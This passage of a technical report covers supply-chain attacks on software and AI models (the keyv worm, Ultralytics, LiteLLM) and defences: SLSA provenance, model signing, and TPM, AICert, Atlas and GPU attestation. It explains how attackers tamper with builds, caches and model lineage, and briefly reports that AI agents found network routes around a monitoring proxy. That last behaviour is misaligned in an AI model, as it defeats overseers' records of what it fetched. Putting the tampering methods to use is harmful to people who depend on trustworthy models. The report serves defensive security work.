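The company Aikido gave the highest early estimate by researchers, 868 packages and 1,381 versions. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reported at the time that nobody could reproduce it from a complete public list. The worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages, so version counts are about five times higher than package counts, and the figure in SC Media may come from confusing the two. The best-supported total is about 450 packages.

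Researchers also disagree about the provenance of the packages that the worm published. Likhith writes that the worm attached provenance it had generated itself. Datadog Security Labs found that the code for this runs only inside one project's release workflow, and that the worm's ordinary method of spreading, with a stolen npm token, generates no provenance. Datadog's account is more convincing because it identifies when each part of the code runs, though it is based on reading the code rather than checking all 433 packages. If it is right, most of the packages the worm infected lacked provenance, like the later Ultralytics versions and unlike keyv. The code written for that one project also confirms the weakness in trusted publishing mentioned above, because it was designed to request a publishing token from inside a legitimate job.

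Pinning dependencies protected most jobs, but not all. StepSecurity searched about 44,000 public build runs, all monitored by its own tool, for connections to the attacker's server. Apart from its own tests, it found ten, all from Backstage, a widely used platform for software teams. Backstage had pinned its dependencies, but its tests create a new application each time and install the latest version of everything that application needs, ignoring the pinned list. Likhith found no evidence that Backstage lost any credentials. An AI developer has the same gap if it pins the packages for its main training job but lets evaluation or test jobs install the newest versions.

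### Missing evidence and true evidence

Attestation can fail to expose a bad release because the release has no attestation, because the attestation leaves something out, or because it accurately describes a build that was bad from the start.

| Method of attack | Cases | Provenance | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload with a stolen token, outside the pipeline | Later Ultralytics versions; LiteLLM; probably most packages the worm published | Missing | Mandatory verification |
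| Interference during the build | Earlier Ultralytics versions | Identifies the real workflow but not the altered cache | Isolated builds |
| Malicious code in the source | keyv and ten related packages | True | Review of source changes |

Missing evidence protects users only if a registry or installer rejects the package because of it. That rule must specify which repository and workflow each package should come from. Otherwise, an attacker could build malware in their own repository and attach valid provenance to it. The rule would have blocked the Ultralytics uploads of 7 December. LiteLLM would first have had to attest its ordinary releases, or the rule would have rejected those too. Maintainers also need to revoke their old tokens. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI began work on detecting tokens left unused while a project publishes by the newer method.

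The higher SLSA build levels require isolated builds, which start from a clean state that other jobs cannot influence. For Ultralytics, this would have meant building releases without the shared cache. Training pipelines rely heavily on caches because items such as tokenized datasets and compiled GPU code are slow to recreate. Suppose the company from the earlier sections attests its raw data and training code, but the job loads a cached copy of the tokenized data without checking its digest. An intruder who alters that copy changes the model, but the provenance still lists the right dataset. Where isolation is too slow, the job should at least record the digest of every cached file as an input.

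Isolation doesn't help when the declared source is malicious, as with keyv. The usual control is to require a second person to approve each change before it reaches the main branch. PyPI also recommends an approval step before publication. These measures work only if the approver uses an account the attacker doesn't control, which is hard to arrange for a package with one maintainer. Reviewers would probably have stopped the keyv release because of its large unreadable file, but they might well miss the small edit to a grading program described in section 2.

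Waiting before installing a new version helps in all of these cases and needs no attestation. In July 2026, GitHub introduced a default three-day delay for the routine version updates that its Dependabot service proposes, with an exception for security fixes. The first malicious version of Ultralytics remained available for twelve hours and LiteLLM's for at most about three, and npm had withdrawn all eleven of the original keyv group by that evening. The delay works because other people install or scan the package first and report what they find. It would be much less effective against malware that stays inactive for a week.

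### When a repository changes hands

All of these controls assume that the repository recorded in an attestation still belongs to the people users trust. A flaw in npm's version of trusted publishing undermined that assumption. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes research by the company Bloom Security, which found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns to it. If a maintainer renames an account and a stranger registers the old name, a registry that checks only the name may accept the stranger's workflow as the trusted publisher.

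Such an attacker needs no stolen password and no access to the original code. The provenance would carry a valid signature and the expected repository name, so a user who compared it with earlier releases by name would see no difference. Bloom identified more than 1,500 exposed packages. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

The exposed packages had about 10 million downloads in total, far fewer than keyv gets in a week. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of them, but an exposed package is not necessarily malicious. The same weakness can arise in a model's lineage. If the company records the model it started from only by the name of a public repository, a later owner of that name could put different weights there. Recording a digest of the weights would reveal the substitution, and recording the repository's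 permanent number would reveal the change of owner.

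## SLSA provenance and model signing: recording how a model was made

SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to forge their provenance. SLSA (2025) announced the current specification, version 1.2, in November 2025. It has a build track with levels 1 to 3 and a new source track with levels 1 to 4. Contributors are drafting two more tracks, for build environments and dependencies. Each track has its own rating, so a package can reach a high build level from source code that nobody reviewed. This is why keyv's valid provenance gave no protection against a malicious commit.

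### The build levels

| Build level | Requirement | Meant to stop | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Any tampering |
| 1 | The platform generates provenance that identifies the output by digest | Mistakes | Anyone can write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes after the build | Code inside the job may interfere with the record |
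| 3 | The platform isolates jobs and keeps the signing key away from them | Tampering during the build | A compromised platform, or malicious source code |

Level 1 requires no signature. The company from the earlier sections could meet it with a script that automatically records the commit, the settings and the output digest of each training job. The record would expose an honest mistake, such as releasing weights trained from a commit that never reached the main repository.

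At level 2, the job has to run on a hosted platform instead of an employee's own machine. SLSA illustrates the benefit with the attack on Codecov, in which someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that users downloaded the software from. Provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. Protection is weaker inside the job, because the platform must have some control that stops the job from editing its own record, but level 2 sets no minimum strength for that control. The aim is to deter people who could be fired or prosecuted for tampering.

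At Level 3, user-defined steps must not be able to access the signing key. The job may still supply the digests of its own outputs. This gives an attacker little extra power, because code that controls a job can already choose what the job produces. The platform must also isolate builds, which includes ensuring that a shared cache never changes the output. The first malicious Ultralytics builds lacked this isolation.

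SLSA also cites SolarWinds as a reason to use the higher levels. Attackers altered the company's build platform so that it inserted malicious code into every build. Level 3 would make such a platform harder to break into, but if an attacker already controls the platform, its provenance can't be trusted at any level.

SLSA level 3 lets a job use the network and requires only a best effort at listing the job's dependencies. A training job could therefore reach level 3 even though its provenance omits a dataset it downloaded. SLSA's first draft had a level 4 that required pinned dependencies, a complete list of them and reproducible builds, and these requirements may return in a future version.

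A checker infers the SLSA level from the build platform's identity, so somebody has to assess the platform first. In SLSA's example of a small software team, the people who run the platform certify it themselves.

### The source track

SLSA's *Source* track grades how a revision of the source code was made. Level 1 requires version control. At level 2, nobody can rewrite the history of a branch, and the hosting system issues an attestation with every new revision, recording who made the change, when, and under which controls. At level 3, the system continuously enforces further controls the organisation chooses, such as tests that must pass before a merge. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree on every change to a protected branch, including edits made during the review.

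If the company switches off any of these controls, even for one afternoon, and someone changes the branch during that time, the company can no longer claim continuous enforcement and has to start again from a new revision.

For the two-person rule at level 4, SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so approval by an AI agent does not count. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that takes instructions from one engineer would probably not qualify. SLSA's reporting format also has no standard value for a revision at level 4, apparently through an oversight.

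SLSA's source track covers material that people wrote or reviewed, which excludes most training data. In SLSA's terms, a dataset is a dependency (the output of an earlier build), so its history has to come from the provenance of the jobs that collected and filtered it.

### Drafts for machines and dependencies

The build track assumes the platform's machines can be trusted. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, would add evidence about them in three levels. At level 1, the platform checks the provenance of the build image, the template from which it starts a virtual machine or container. At level 2, it also compares measurements taken at startup with reference values and links the result to a particular build job. The software that creates the virtual machines takes these measurements, so an attacker who controls that software can falsify them. At level 3, the measurements come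 from the hardware instead.

The draft is inconsistent about how long this protection lasts. One passage says there will be evidence of continuous integrity throughout the environment's lifetime, but level 3 requires only measurements of the initial state. The draft leaves integrity checks during a build to a possible level 4. An April 2026 proposal to revise SLSA's *Build Environment track* makes a narrower claim for level 3, which provides evidence that the environment started from the expected image and is running on genuine hardware that protects its memory. This narrower claim is the safer one to rely on for a training job that runs for weeks.

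Neither version is ready for a large training cluster. Both require a hosted platform and defer support for builds that run on physical machines without virtualisation to a future version. The published draft's section on distributed builds, which run on several machines at once, contains only the word "TODO".

The draft dependency track would require a signed record for each package that a platform takes in. SLSA describes three levels:

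- **Level 1** records the package's identity.
- **Level 2** sends every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, through a controlled route.
- **Level 3** blocks any way around that route and keeps package code away from the signing system, so that a worm such as Shai-Hulud cannot forge the record.

Each operator would still decide whether to scan packages or wait before installing them.

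### A provenance statement for a fine-tuning job

A SLSA provenance statement combines two formats. in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain, supplies the general form, with a subject and a predicate. SLSA specifies what the predicate must contain. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on customer-support conversations. In simplified form, with shortened digests, the statement might look like this:

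```
subject
  name:            support-assistant (manifest of 14 files)
  sha256:          9f2c…
predicateType:     SLSA provenance, version 1
buildDefinition
  buildType:       fine-tuning job, template 2
  externalParameters
    repository:    assistant-training, branch main
    config:        finetune.yaml
    baseModel:     base-8b
    dataset:       support-dialogues, August release
  internalParameters
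    gpuPool:       pool 3
  resolvedDependencies
    assistant-training    gitCommit  41be…
    base-8b               sha256     c07a…
    support-dialogues     sha256     5d19…
    container image       sha256     e833…
runDetails
  builder.id:      company training platform, isolated mode
  invocationId:    job 5210
  startedOn:       12 August 2026, 09:14 UTC
  finishedOn:      13 August 2026, 02:40 UTC
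  byproducts:      training log, sha256 77d0…
```

SLSA separates build parameters by who controls them. External parameters come from the user who launches the job, so a checker has to compare them with expected values and should reject any field it does not recognise. At level 3, the provenance must list every external parameter, including any setting that an engineer overrides on the command line.

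The platform supplies the internal parameters, which are optional and which checkers do not need to verify. Details of the GPUs and their drivers would normally go here, so a level 3 statement can leave them out, but Tan and colleagues include both in their proposed claims for a training run.

The dataset appears twice. The external parameter contains the name the user requested, and the resolved dependency contains the digest of what the platform fetched. The settings in finetune.yaml don't need their own entries because the commit digest covers that file.

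The builder identity stands for everything a checker has to trust about the platform, including its hardware and the people who run it. Any less secure debugging mode must have a different identity. Checkers must accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, so that they reject a signature made with one platform's key for another platform's job.

Byproducts are files that may help with debugging or investigating an incident. SLSA advises listing only those likely to be useful and hard to reproduce, such as training checkpoints. But a checkpoint that another job starts from belongs among the subjects, so that a checker can trace the lineage.

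### Signing the files of a model

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing all the files of a model together. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine the genuine weights of one version with the genuine tokenizer of another. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also hosts SLSA. NVIDIA has used it for every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

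CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the steps:

1. The signing tool computes a digest for every file. It can process files in parallel and split very large ones into portions.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest with a fixed layout. A single root digest can then represent the whole model in other documents, such as the provenance statement above.
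3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement and signs it. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, an envelope keeps the statement and the signature in one file.
4. It adds the certificate or other material needed for verification and saves the result next to the model, without changing the model's own files.

To verify a model, the user first decides whether to trust the signer's identity. The tool then checks the signature, recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. A user who needs only one of several weight formats can check just the files for that format. Files on disk that the manifest doesn't list also need attention, because an attacker could add a malicious script to a model whose original files all verify.

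Sigstore published timings for several models in its April 2024 documentation. Falcon-7B, which is 14 gigabytes, took about two seconds each to sign and verify. A 215-megabyte model took about one second each. At Falcon-7B's rate, a 64-gigabyte checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model would take around ten seconds. The timings predate version 1.0 of the tool and will vary with the machine, but signing and verifying clearly take very little time compared with training.

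#### Who can sign

OpenSSF allows several ways of signing a model. With a bare key or a self-signed certificate, users need a separate, trustworthy way to learn whose key it is. A company can instead issue certificates through its own certificate authority. *Model Signing*, the software package's documentation, also lists hardware devices that hold the key.

The recommended option is Sigstore, the project behind the one-time keys and transparency log that package registries use. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* applies the same procedure to models. The signer proves its identity through a login service, and users can verify the signature even after the short-lived certificate expires. The certificate can identify either a developer or an automated job. A job's identity is more informative because it at least indicates which automated process signed the model, while a developer can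 sign any file on a laptop.

The log makes it visible when a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, though Sigstore presents the log as a way to stop such releases. Someone at the company has to monitor the log to notice one. A company that wants to keep its models' names and dates secret can run a private instance of Sigstore, but outsiders can't monitor it unless the company gives them access.

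Sigstore's proposed integration into training frameworks raises a harder problem. The framework would automatically sign a model when a developer saves it as usual, so the training job would need to be able to obtain a signing certificate. Any malicious library running inside the job could then obtain one too and sign any model, much as the keyv worm was designed to request a publishing token from inside a legitimate job. SLSA's build level 3 prevents this for provenance by keeping the key away from the job, but CoSAI's signing steps include no such separation.

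### Before and after the signature

Provenance describes what happened to a model before it was signed, and the signature protects the model from then on. OpenSSF points out that public model hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its developer intended during training.

Suppose a fine-tuning job finishes on 13 August, an insider replaces the weights on the 14th, and a release engineer signs the model on the 15th. The signature will verify because it covers the replacement files. But the provenance contains the digest of the weights the job produced, and that digest won't match the released weights. A user has to compare both records to discover the swap. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and adding another attestation at publication.

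Legitimate changes also alter the digest. If the release team converts the weights to a more compact number format on 14 August, the conversion needs its own provenance, with the old digest as an input and the new one as the output. Without that provenance, a checker cannot distinguish the conversion from the attack.

CoSAI overstates what signing achieves. It claims that signatures completely eliminate the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this depends on users verifying the signature and knowing whose signature to expect. A hub could also serve an older, correctly signed version with a known flaw. CoSAI also suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence, but offers no legal argument for this.

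### Provenance for training runs

Google (2023) argued that signatures and SLSA provenance, already useful for ordinary software, would also help secure machine-learning models. The model-transparency project, which developed the signing tool, built a proof of concept. According to Sigstore, it trains a model on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images, using GitHub Actions or Google Cloud, then generates provenance for the saved model.

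The trial did not support accelerators, which rules out training almost any modern language model. Later publications do not indicate that it has become a production tool. When Sigstore announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, it still called trusted provenance for machine-learning jobs a future step. In September 2025, CoSAI likewise described support for signed provenance as an aim for later releases.

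Even at level 3, SLSA permits a build service without GPUs to send the training to an outside cluster. If the build service writes the provenance without any information from the cluster, SLSA imposes no requirements on the cluster. A model could thus have level 3 provenance even though it was trained on machines that nobody had assessed. Anyone who counts models with level 3 provenance as covered should first check whether the builder identity includes the machines that did the training.

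Long training runs fit poorly with SLSA's idea of a build as one job that starts, runs and ends. The Olmo 3 run, for example, moved to a larger set of GPUs partway through. A developer could treat each stretch between restarts as a separate build that outputs a checkpoint, which the next build takes as input. This would produce evidence before the whole run is over, but the chain to verify would be longer.

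Engineers may also intervene during a run, for example to lower the learning rate when the loss jumps. At level 3, a platform may allow such remote interventions only if it records each one as an external parameter in the provenance. Otherwise the provenance would omit these changes, and anyone who used it to repeat the run would get a different model.

Hashing 1,000 checkpoints of 64 gigabytes each would take less than three hours in total, at ten seconds per checkpoint. Storing and verifying 1,000 attestations would be harder, and most of them would be for checkpoints that the company will never release.

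Inputs fetched during a run are the most serious mismatch. If a script downloads a second script, which then downloads a dataset, SLSA recommends listing all of them, but a platform that misses one still conforms to level 3. In reinforcement learning, an agent may read web pages that nobody could have listed in advance. The platform could route all requests through a proxy that records a digest of every response. This works only if the proxy is the agent's only route to the network, and OpenAI's agents found other routes.

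### Dataset manifests and bills of materials

A provenance statement cannot practically list billions of documents, but it can include one digest that covers them all. The company computes a digest of each data file, lists the digests in a manifest and records the manifest's own digest as an input to the training job. Sigstore plans to extend model signing to datasets. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explores how publishers could use Sigstore to prove properties of the datasets behind their models.

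A manifest identifies the files but doesn't record how the job used them, so the provenance also has to cover the data order and mixing proportions, for example by including the digest of a configuration file.

If the data is private, the company can arrange the digests in a hash tree, where each node is the digest of the two nodes below it. The company can then prove that one of 1,000 files belongs to the dataset by showing an auditor that file and about ten digests, without revealing the other files. Proving that a particular document is absent is much harder, since the document could be inside any of the files.

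Digests can also unintentionally reveal which public datasets the company used, because anyone with a copy of a dataset can compute its digests and look for them in a published manifest. To avoid this, the company could publish only a verification summary, in which a verifier attests that it checked the full provenance and reports the result. Outsiders would then have to trust the verifier.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, mainly so that users can find known vulnerabilities and licence problems. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, so that a company can also find the models affected by a poisoned dataset. SLSA distinguishes these lists from provenance, which is usually less detailed but provides evidence about the build process. A list can also have its own provenance to show how it was created. CoSAI mentions SPDX, an international standard for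 bills of materials, as an alternative format for model manifests, but considers it more elaborate than a signature needs.

CoSAI also wants developers to sign claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score. Users would decide which signers to trust and could stop trusting any who made a false claim. This approach is reasonable for benchmark scores, which anyone with the weights and the test can check. It works less well for claims about training data, because outsiders may never find out that a claim was false.

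CoSAI defines three maturity levels for these practices. The first covers signatures on a model's files. The second links the model to the models and datasets it depends on, and the third adds structured claims that software can check automatically, for example to reject models trained on untrusted data. CoSAI's levels measure how much the claims cover, whereas SLSA's build levels measure how hard the claims are to forge. A company could apparently reach CoSAI's highest level, as described, with detailed statements that an engineer typed by hand. Those statements would not meet even SLSA's build level 1, which requires the platform to generate the provenance automatically.

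## AICert and Atlas: attesting the machines that train a model

An intruder who controls the training platform can falsify its provenance, so an outsider also needs evidence about the platform's machines. Two research projects have attached such evidence to models. AICert, from Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, uses measured boot, a long-established technique. Atlas, from Intel Labs, adds hardware that protects the training job while it runs.

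### Measured boot

When a server starts, its firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the core of the operating system, which starts everything else. In measured boot, each program in this chain computes a digest of the next one before running it and sends the digest to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

The TPM keeps between 8 and 24 registers, each large enough for one digest. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which replaces the contents by the rule

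new value = H(old value, measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If a register starts at zero and the server measures its firmware (m₁), boot loader (m₂) and operating system (m₃), the register ends up with

H(H(H(0, m₁), m₂), m₃).

Changing any of the three measurements, or their order, changes the final value. Suppose an intruder has replaced the boot loader. The firmware extends the register with the digest of the altered loader before the loader runs, so the malicious code starts too late to prevent its own measurement. It can extend the register again, but to get back to the expected value it would need an input for which H returns one particular result, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Restarting the machine clears the register, but measurement then starts from the beginning. *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), the Internet Engineering Task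 Force's guidance on attesting network equipment, requires that there be no way to reset the registers without running the first measuring code again.

A register's final value doesn't reveal which programs ran, so the machine also keeps a log of every measurement. A remote check then works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the machine an unpredictable number.
2. The TPM signs this number together with the current register values. The signed report is called a quote.
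3. The machine sends the quote and the log. The verifier checks the signature, repeats the extensions listed in the log and compares the results with the quote.
4. If they match, the verifier compares each digest in the log with its reference value.

The log needs no signature, because an edited log would no longer reproduce the signed values. Operating systems often start programs in a varying order. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that there may then be no single correct value for the final register, and the verifier has to judge each log entry separately, which is more complex than comparing only the final value.

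Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement, so the manufacturer has to protect that code in some other way, such as putting it in memory that nobody can rewrite. If an insider alters the firmware before the manufacturer computes its reference value, the altered firmware will pass. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of a running system's memory to future research, so a quote does not reveal changes made there after startup.

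### AICert: binding a fine-tuning job to a machine

AICert applies measured boot to fine-tuning. The user supplies a configuration file that names a base model, a dataset and the training settings. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the tool starts a cloud virtual machine from a prepared system image and runs the fine-tuning with the open-source program Axolotl, extending registers with digests of the inputs and outputs. It then requests a quote and returns it to the user in a certificate. The project's code repository, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), describes the contents of several registers.

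| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Firmware measurements |
| 4 | Operating system image |
| 12, 13 | Start-up options and extensions, which must be zero because AICert allows none |
| 14 | Training inputs |
| 15 | Certificate of the server program that runs the job |
| 8 | Output weights |

The TPM signs all these values together but has no information about the training itself, so its signature would still be valid if the software had put the digest of an unrelated model into register 8. A verifier can rule that out only by using the boot registers to identify the system image and then reading the image's source code to confirm that it records the weights Axolotl has just produced. Mithril Security accepts this and asks outsiders to inspect its operating system, server and verification program.

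AICert runs the training in a container with no network connection, which can use only the model and data loaded at the start. The host machine can still look up internet addresses and contact Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These network rules are part of the system image, so an image with different rules produces a different value in register 4. An intruder who gained administrator rights after startup could change the rules in memory without affecting the register, although Mithril Security claims that any change to the rules would show up there.

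AICert's documentation lists the cloud provider as trusted, although Aguirre and Millet write that modern hardware removes the need for a trusted third party. The TPM is virtual, as Millet confirms in *AICert v1.0*. Azure runs it as a program in place of a separate chip, so Azure could forge a certificate. A certificate is still useful to a customer who trusts Microsoft more than the company that trained the model. It would be much less useful if that company ran its own cloud.

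Aguirre and Millet acknowledge most of the project's other limits. AICert works only on Azure and only with data that is publicly available online. No third party has audited it, and nobody has tested how well it withstands attack. It also covers fine-tuning but not training from scratch, which undermines Millet's claim that developers can use AICert to prove they did not train a model on copyrighted or personal data. The repository's sample configuration fine-tunes TinyLlama, a small model pre-trained on about 3 trillion tokens, on 2,000 examples. The certificate would identify those examples and the finished base model, but not the data used to pre-train it.

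The sample configuration pins the model and dataset with SHA-1, an older hash function. Fedorkow and colleagues advise against SHA-1 because attackers can construct two inputs with the same digest. To exploit this, a dishonest publisher would have to prepare a harmless and a harmful version in advance, so the weakness would not help someone who tampers with an existing dataset later.

AICert also attests little about the GPU. In the repository's sample reference file, registers 1, 2 and 3 all hold the value that results when the firmware adds only a standard marker for the end of its own phase. Register 2 is meant for the start-up code of add-in devices, which include GPUs, so the sample contains no measurement of a GPU. The system image probably covers the GPU's driver, but it does not cover the firmware on the GPU itself. Aguirre and Millet planned to integrate Azure's confidential GPUs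 next. A catalogue of open-source projects last copied the repository's details in May 2025. At that point, the repository's code had not changed since June 2024, and its front page warned against production use.

### Protected virtual machines

A TPM records what started on a machine but doesn't shield the running job from the machine's operator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to do both. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP place a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks access by the host's operating system and administrators. It also measures the virtual machine's contents at launch, and the resulting report has a signature that the verifier can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The verifier therefore doesn't have to trust a virtual TPM that the cloud provider controls.

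This protection assumes that the chip works as designed and that its manufacturer keeps the keys used to attest it secret. It also assumes that no one can learn secrets through a side channel, such as the timing of the job's operations or its pattern of memory access. The code inside the TEE must also be trustworthy. If the job installed a malicious release of a library like LiteLLM, the hardware would protect it along with everything else.

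The overhead on ordinary processors appears modest. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a study in which Chrapek and others, including Spoczynski, fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 under TDX and an older Intel technology with less than 10% overhead.

### Atlas

Atlas is designed for models that pass through several organisations. The cloud service that runs the training might tamper with a job, and the hub that distributes the model might serve altered files. The producer of a model or dataset might also misstate what went into it. Spoczynski and colleagues account for the possibility that these parties collude. An attacker succeeds by obtaining a genuine signature on a tampered model or false metadata. Atlas trusts the people who use and verify models, and the service that stores the records and reference values.

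Suppose the company rents machines from a cloud provider to fine-tune its customer-support assistant. A client program on the provider's system would do the following:

1. It computes a digest of each input, such as the dataset, the base model and the training code, and has the verification service check it.
2. It checks the measurements of the hardware, firmware and software before the job starts inside a TEE.
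3. While the job runs, it records the settings and the changes to the model's weights.
4. When the job ends, it signs this record and the digests of all inputs and outputs with a key generated in the TEE. The result is called a transformation attestation.
5. It submits the attestation to a transparency log, which the prototype builds on Sigstore's log.

In Atlas, each transformation attestation also contains the digests of the attestations for its inputs, so a fine-tuning record refers to one particular record of how the base model was made. If somebody replaced that record, the digest would no longer match. SLSA provenance links two steps by the file that passes between them, so somebody could create two conflicting histories for the same file and show different ones to different customers.

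The verifier first checks the signatures and compares the model's digest with its reference value. It then examines the TEE evidence to see whether the expected software carried out the expected operations. Finally, it follows the chain of attestations back as far as its policy requires. Two customers could therefore both report that a model passed, even if one traced it back to the raw data and the other only to the last fine-tuning job.

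Spoczynski and colleagues write that the log makes producers' intentional omissions detectable. This holds only for inputs that enter while the Atlas client is monitoring, not for documents that a producer mixed into a dataset before the first digest.

#### The prototype and its tests

The prototype works with Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs. Its client runs in a container beside the training job and writes records in C2PA, a format first used to trace the origin of photographs and video. A separate service supplies the TDX evidence. The paper does not state clearly whether the client and this service both run inside the protected virtual machine. If the client ran outside the virtual machine, a dishonest provider could give the client false digests and have them signed.

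The Atlas implementation also puts the verification service inside the client, for simplicity. The cloud provider runs the client and is a possible attacker in Atlas's threat model, so in a real deployment someone else would have to run the verification.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, and BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The BGE tests ran on Intel Xeon processors and used two base models with about 2 billion parameters each. Training overhead stayed below 8% in every test, and most of it came from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching earlier results cut it by up to half.

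The researchers call these performance results preliminary and plan more extensive benchmarks. They do not report absolute running times or the number of runs. In their security analysis, they reason about which attacks Atlas should detect but do not describe trying any of them. An 8% overhead on Olmo 3's 47 days of pre-training would add almost four days, but tests on small models cannot establish the overhead at that scale. Atlas doesn't yet coordinate TEEs across several training machines, which such a run would need.

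*AIBoMGen* (2026) avoids some of this complexity by relying on a neutral training platform instead of a TEE. The platform monitors each job, hashes its inputs and outputs, records the container image and settings, and signs the result. The developer's own code cannot simply report false values, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs the platform, and Atlas is designed to reduce that kind of trust.

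### What a GPU can report

Neither project's evidence covers the GPU itself. Atlas secures data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues name attestation for accelerators as a gap. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that early confidential computing protected only the main processor and its memory. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

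A Hopper GPU in confidential mode divides its memory into a protected and an unprotected region. As ACM Queue describes, hardware firewalls prevent the main processor and neighbouring GPUs from reaching the protected region. The GPU can process data there at full speed.

The GPU can also attest to its own state. During manufacture, NVIDIA puts a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU, the generation after Hopper. Software, firmware and the host machine never have access to the key. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists the contents of a GPU's report as hardware settings, firmware, the state after startup, the state during operation, low-level driver code and some signed data in a proprietary format. NVIDIA publishes signed reference values for each driver and firmware version, and a verifier compares the report with them.

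NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier learns. The latest version of the result has 31 detailed entries, including whether the measurements match, whether the report contains the verifier's unpredictable number, whether the certificates are still valid, which driver and firmware versions are installed, and whether debugging functions are switched off. No entry identifies a training job, a dataset or a set of weights.

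The company would therefore need software in the protected virtual machine to record the job and link its record to the GPU's report. It could link them by requesting both reports with the same unpredictable number. Intel describes a setup in which its own verification service works alongside NVIDIA's, which checks the GPU. NVIDIA designs the GPU, vouches for its signing key, publishes the reference values and can also run the verifier. A customer can run a verifier locally but still needs NVIDIA's reference values.

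According to its privacy notice, the service also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. A developer that attested its whole cluster every day would therefore tell NVIDIA roughly which GPUs it was using and when.

A GPU can fail a check even if no one has tampered with it. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off faulty memory channels and continue to work. This changes their measurements, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than version 550.127.05 treat the repair as a mismatch. An operator who saw only the failure could not tell the repaired GPU from a compromised one. If such failures are common, staff may start to ignore them.

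### From one GPU to a cluster

Large models train on many GPUs, which constantly exchange data over fast connections such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The firewall that protects a single Hopper GPU also blocks neighbouring GPUs, so training across several GPUs requires a different mode.

| Hardware and mode | Protected together | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | One GPU | Neighbours cannot reach protected memory |
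| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Eight GPUs and four switches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Up to eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A whole rack | Near-unencrypted speed, according to NVIDIA |

In Protected PCIe mode, all eight GPUs belong to one protected virtual machine. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches that connect them, and left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell has encryption hardware built into NVLink. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, this hardware runs at close to the speed of the link. Software support came later than the chips, but one user in the thread reports working systems with eight B200 GPUs. The entry for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, comes from NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a marketing page.

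These modes protect a server or a rack, whereas training Olmo 3 used up to 1,024 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is 128 servers, each with its own attestation report. A verifier would have to check that all 128 reports belong to the same job and that no unattested server took part. In the most common form of parallel training, each server computes an update from its share of the data, and the cluster averages the updates. One tampered server could then affect the weights on every other server, even though the other 127 reports would be accurate.

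The network between the servers also needs evidence. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for several of its network cards and for its latest NVLink switch. This can show that a card runs the expected firmware, but not which machines exchanged data through it, so the servers should also verify each other's attestations before connecting, and encrypt the traffic between them. Spoczynski and colleagues list such protocols as future work for Atlas.

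In NVIDIA's own benchmark, Blackwell GPUs with protection switched on ran inference, the use of a finished model, at 98% of their normal speed at best. The slowdown in training could be larger. Calculations inside protected memory need no extra encryption, so most of the slowdown should arise when data enters or leaves a GPU. Inference on one GPU may move little data compared with the amount of calculation, but training on many GPUs exchanges updates at every step, so the speed of link encryption matters much more. NVIDIA omitted that encryption on Hopper, which suggests that the slowdown there was considerable. A developer would have to measure the slowdown on its own cluster before committing to attest a run that lasts for weeks.

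### Physical access

Researchers with physical access to servers have broken attestation on current processors from Intel and AMD. They could make a machine pass verification even though it was no longer protected. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and both leave physical security to whoever operates the servers.

GPU connections have a similar weakness. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can read the traffic. This difficulty protects somewhat against a technician with brief access to the server room, but much less against a government.

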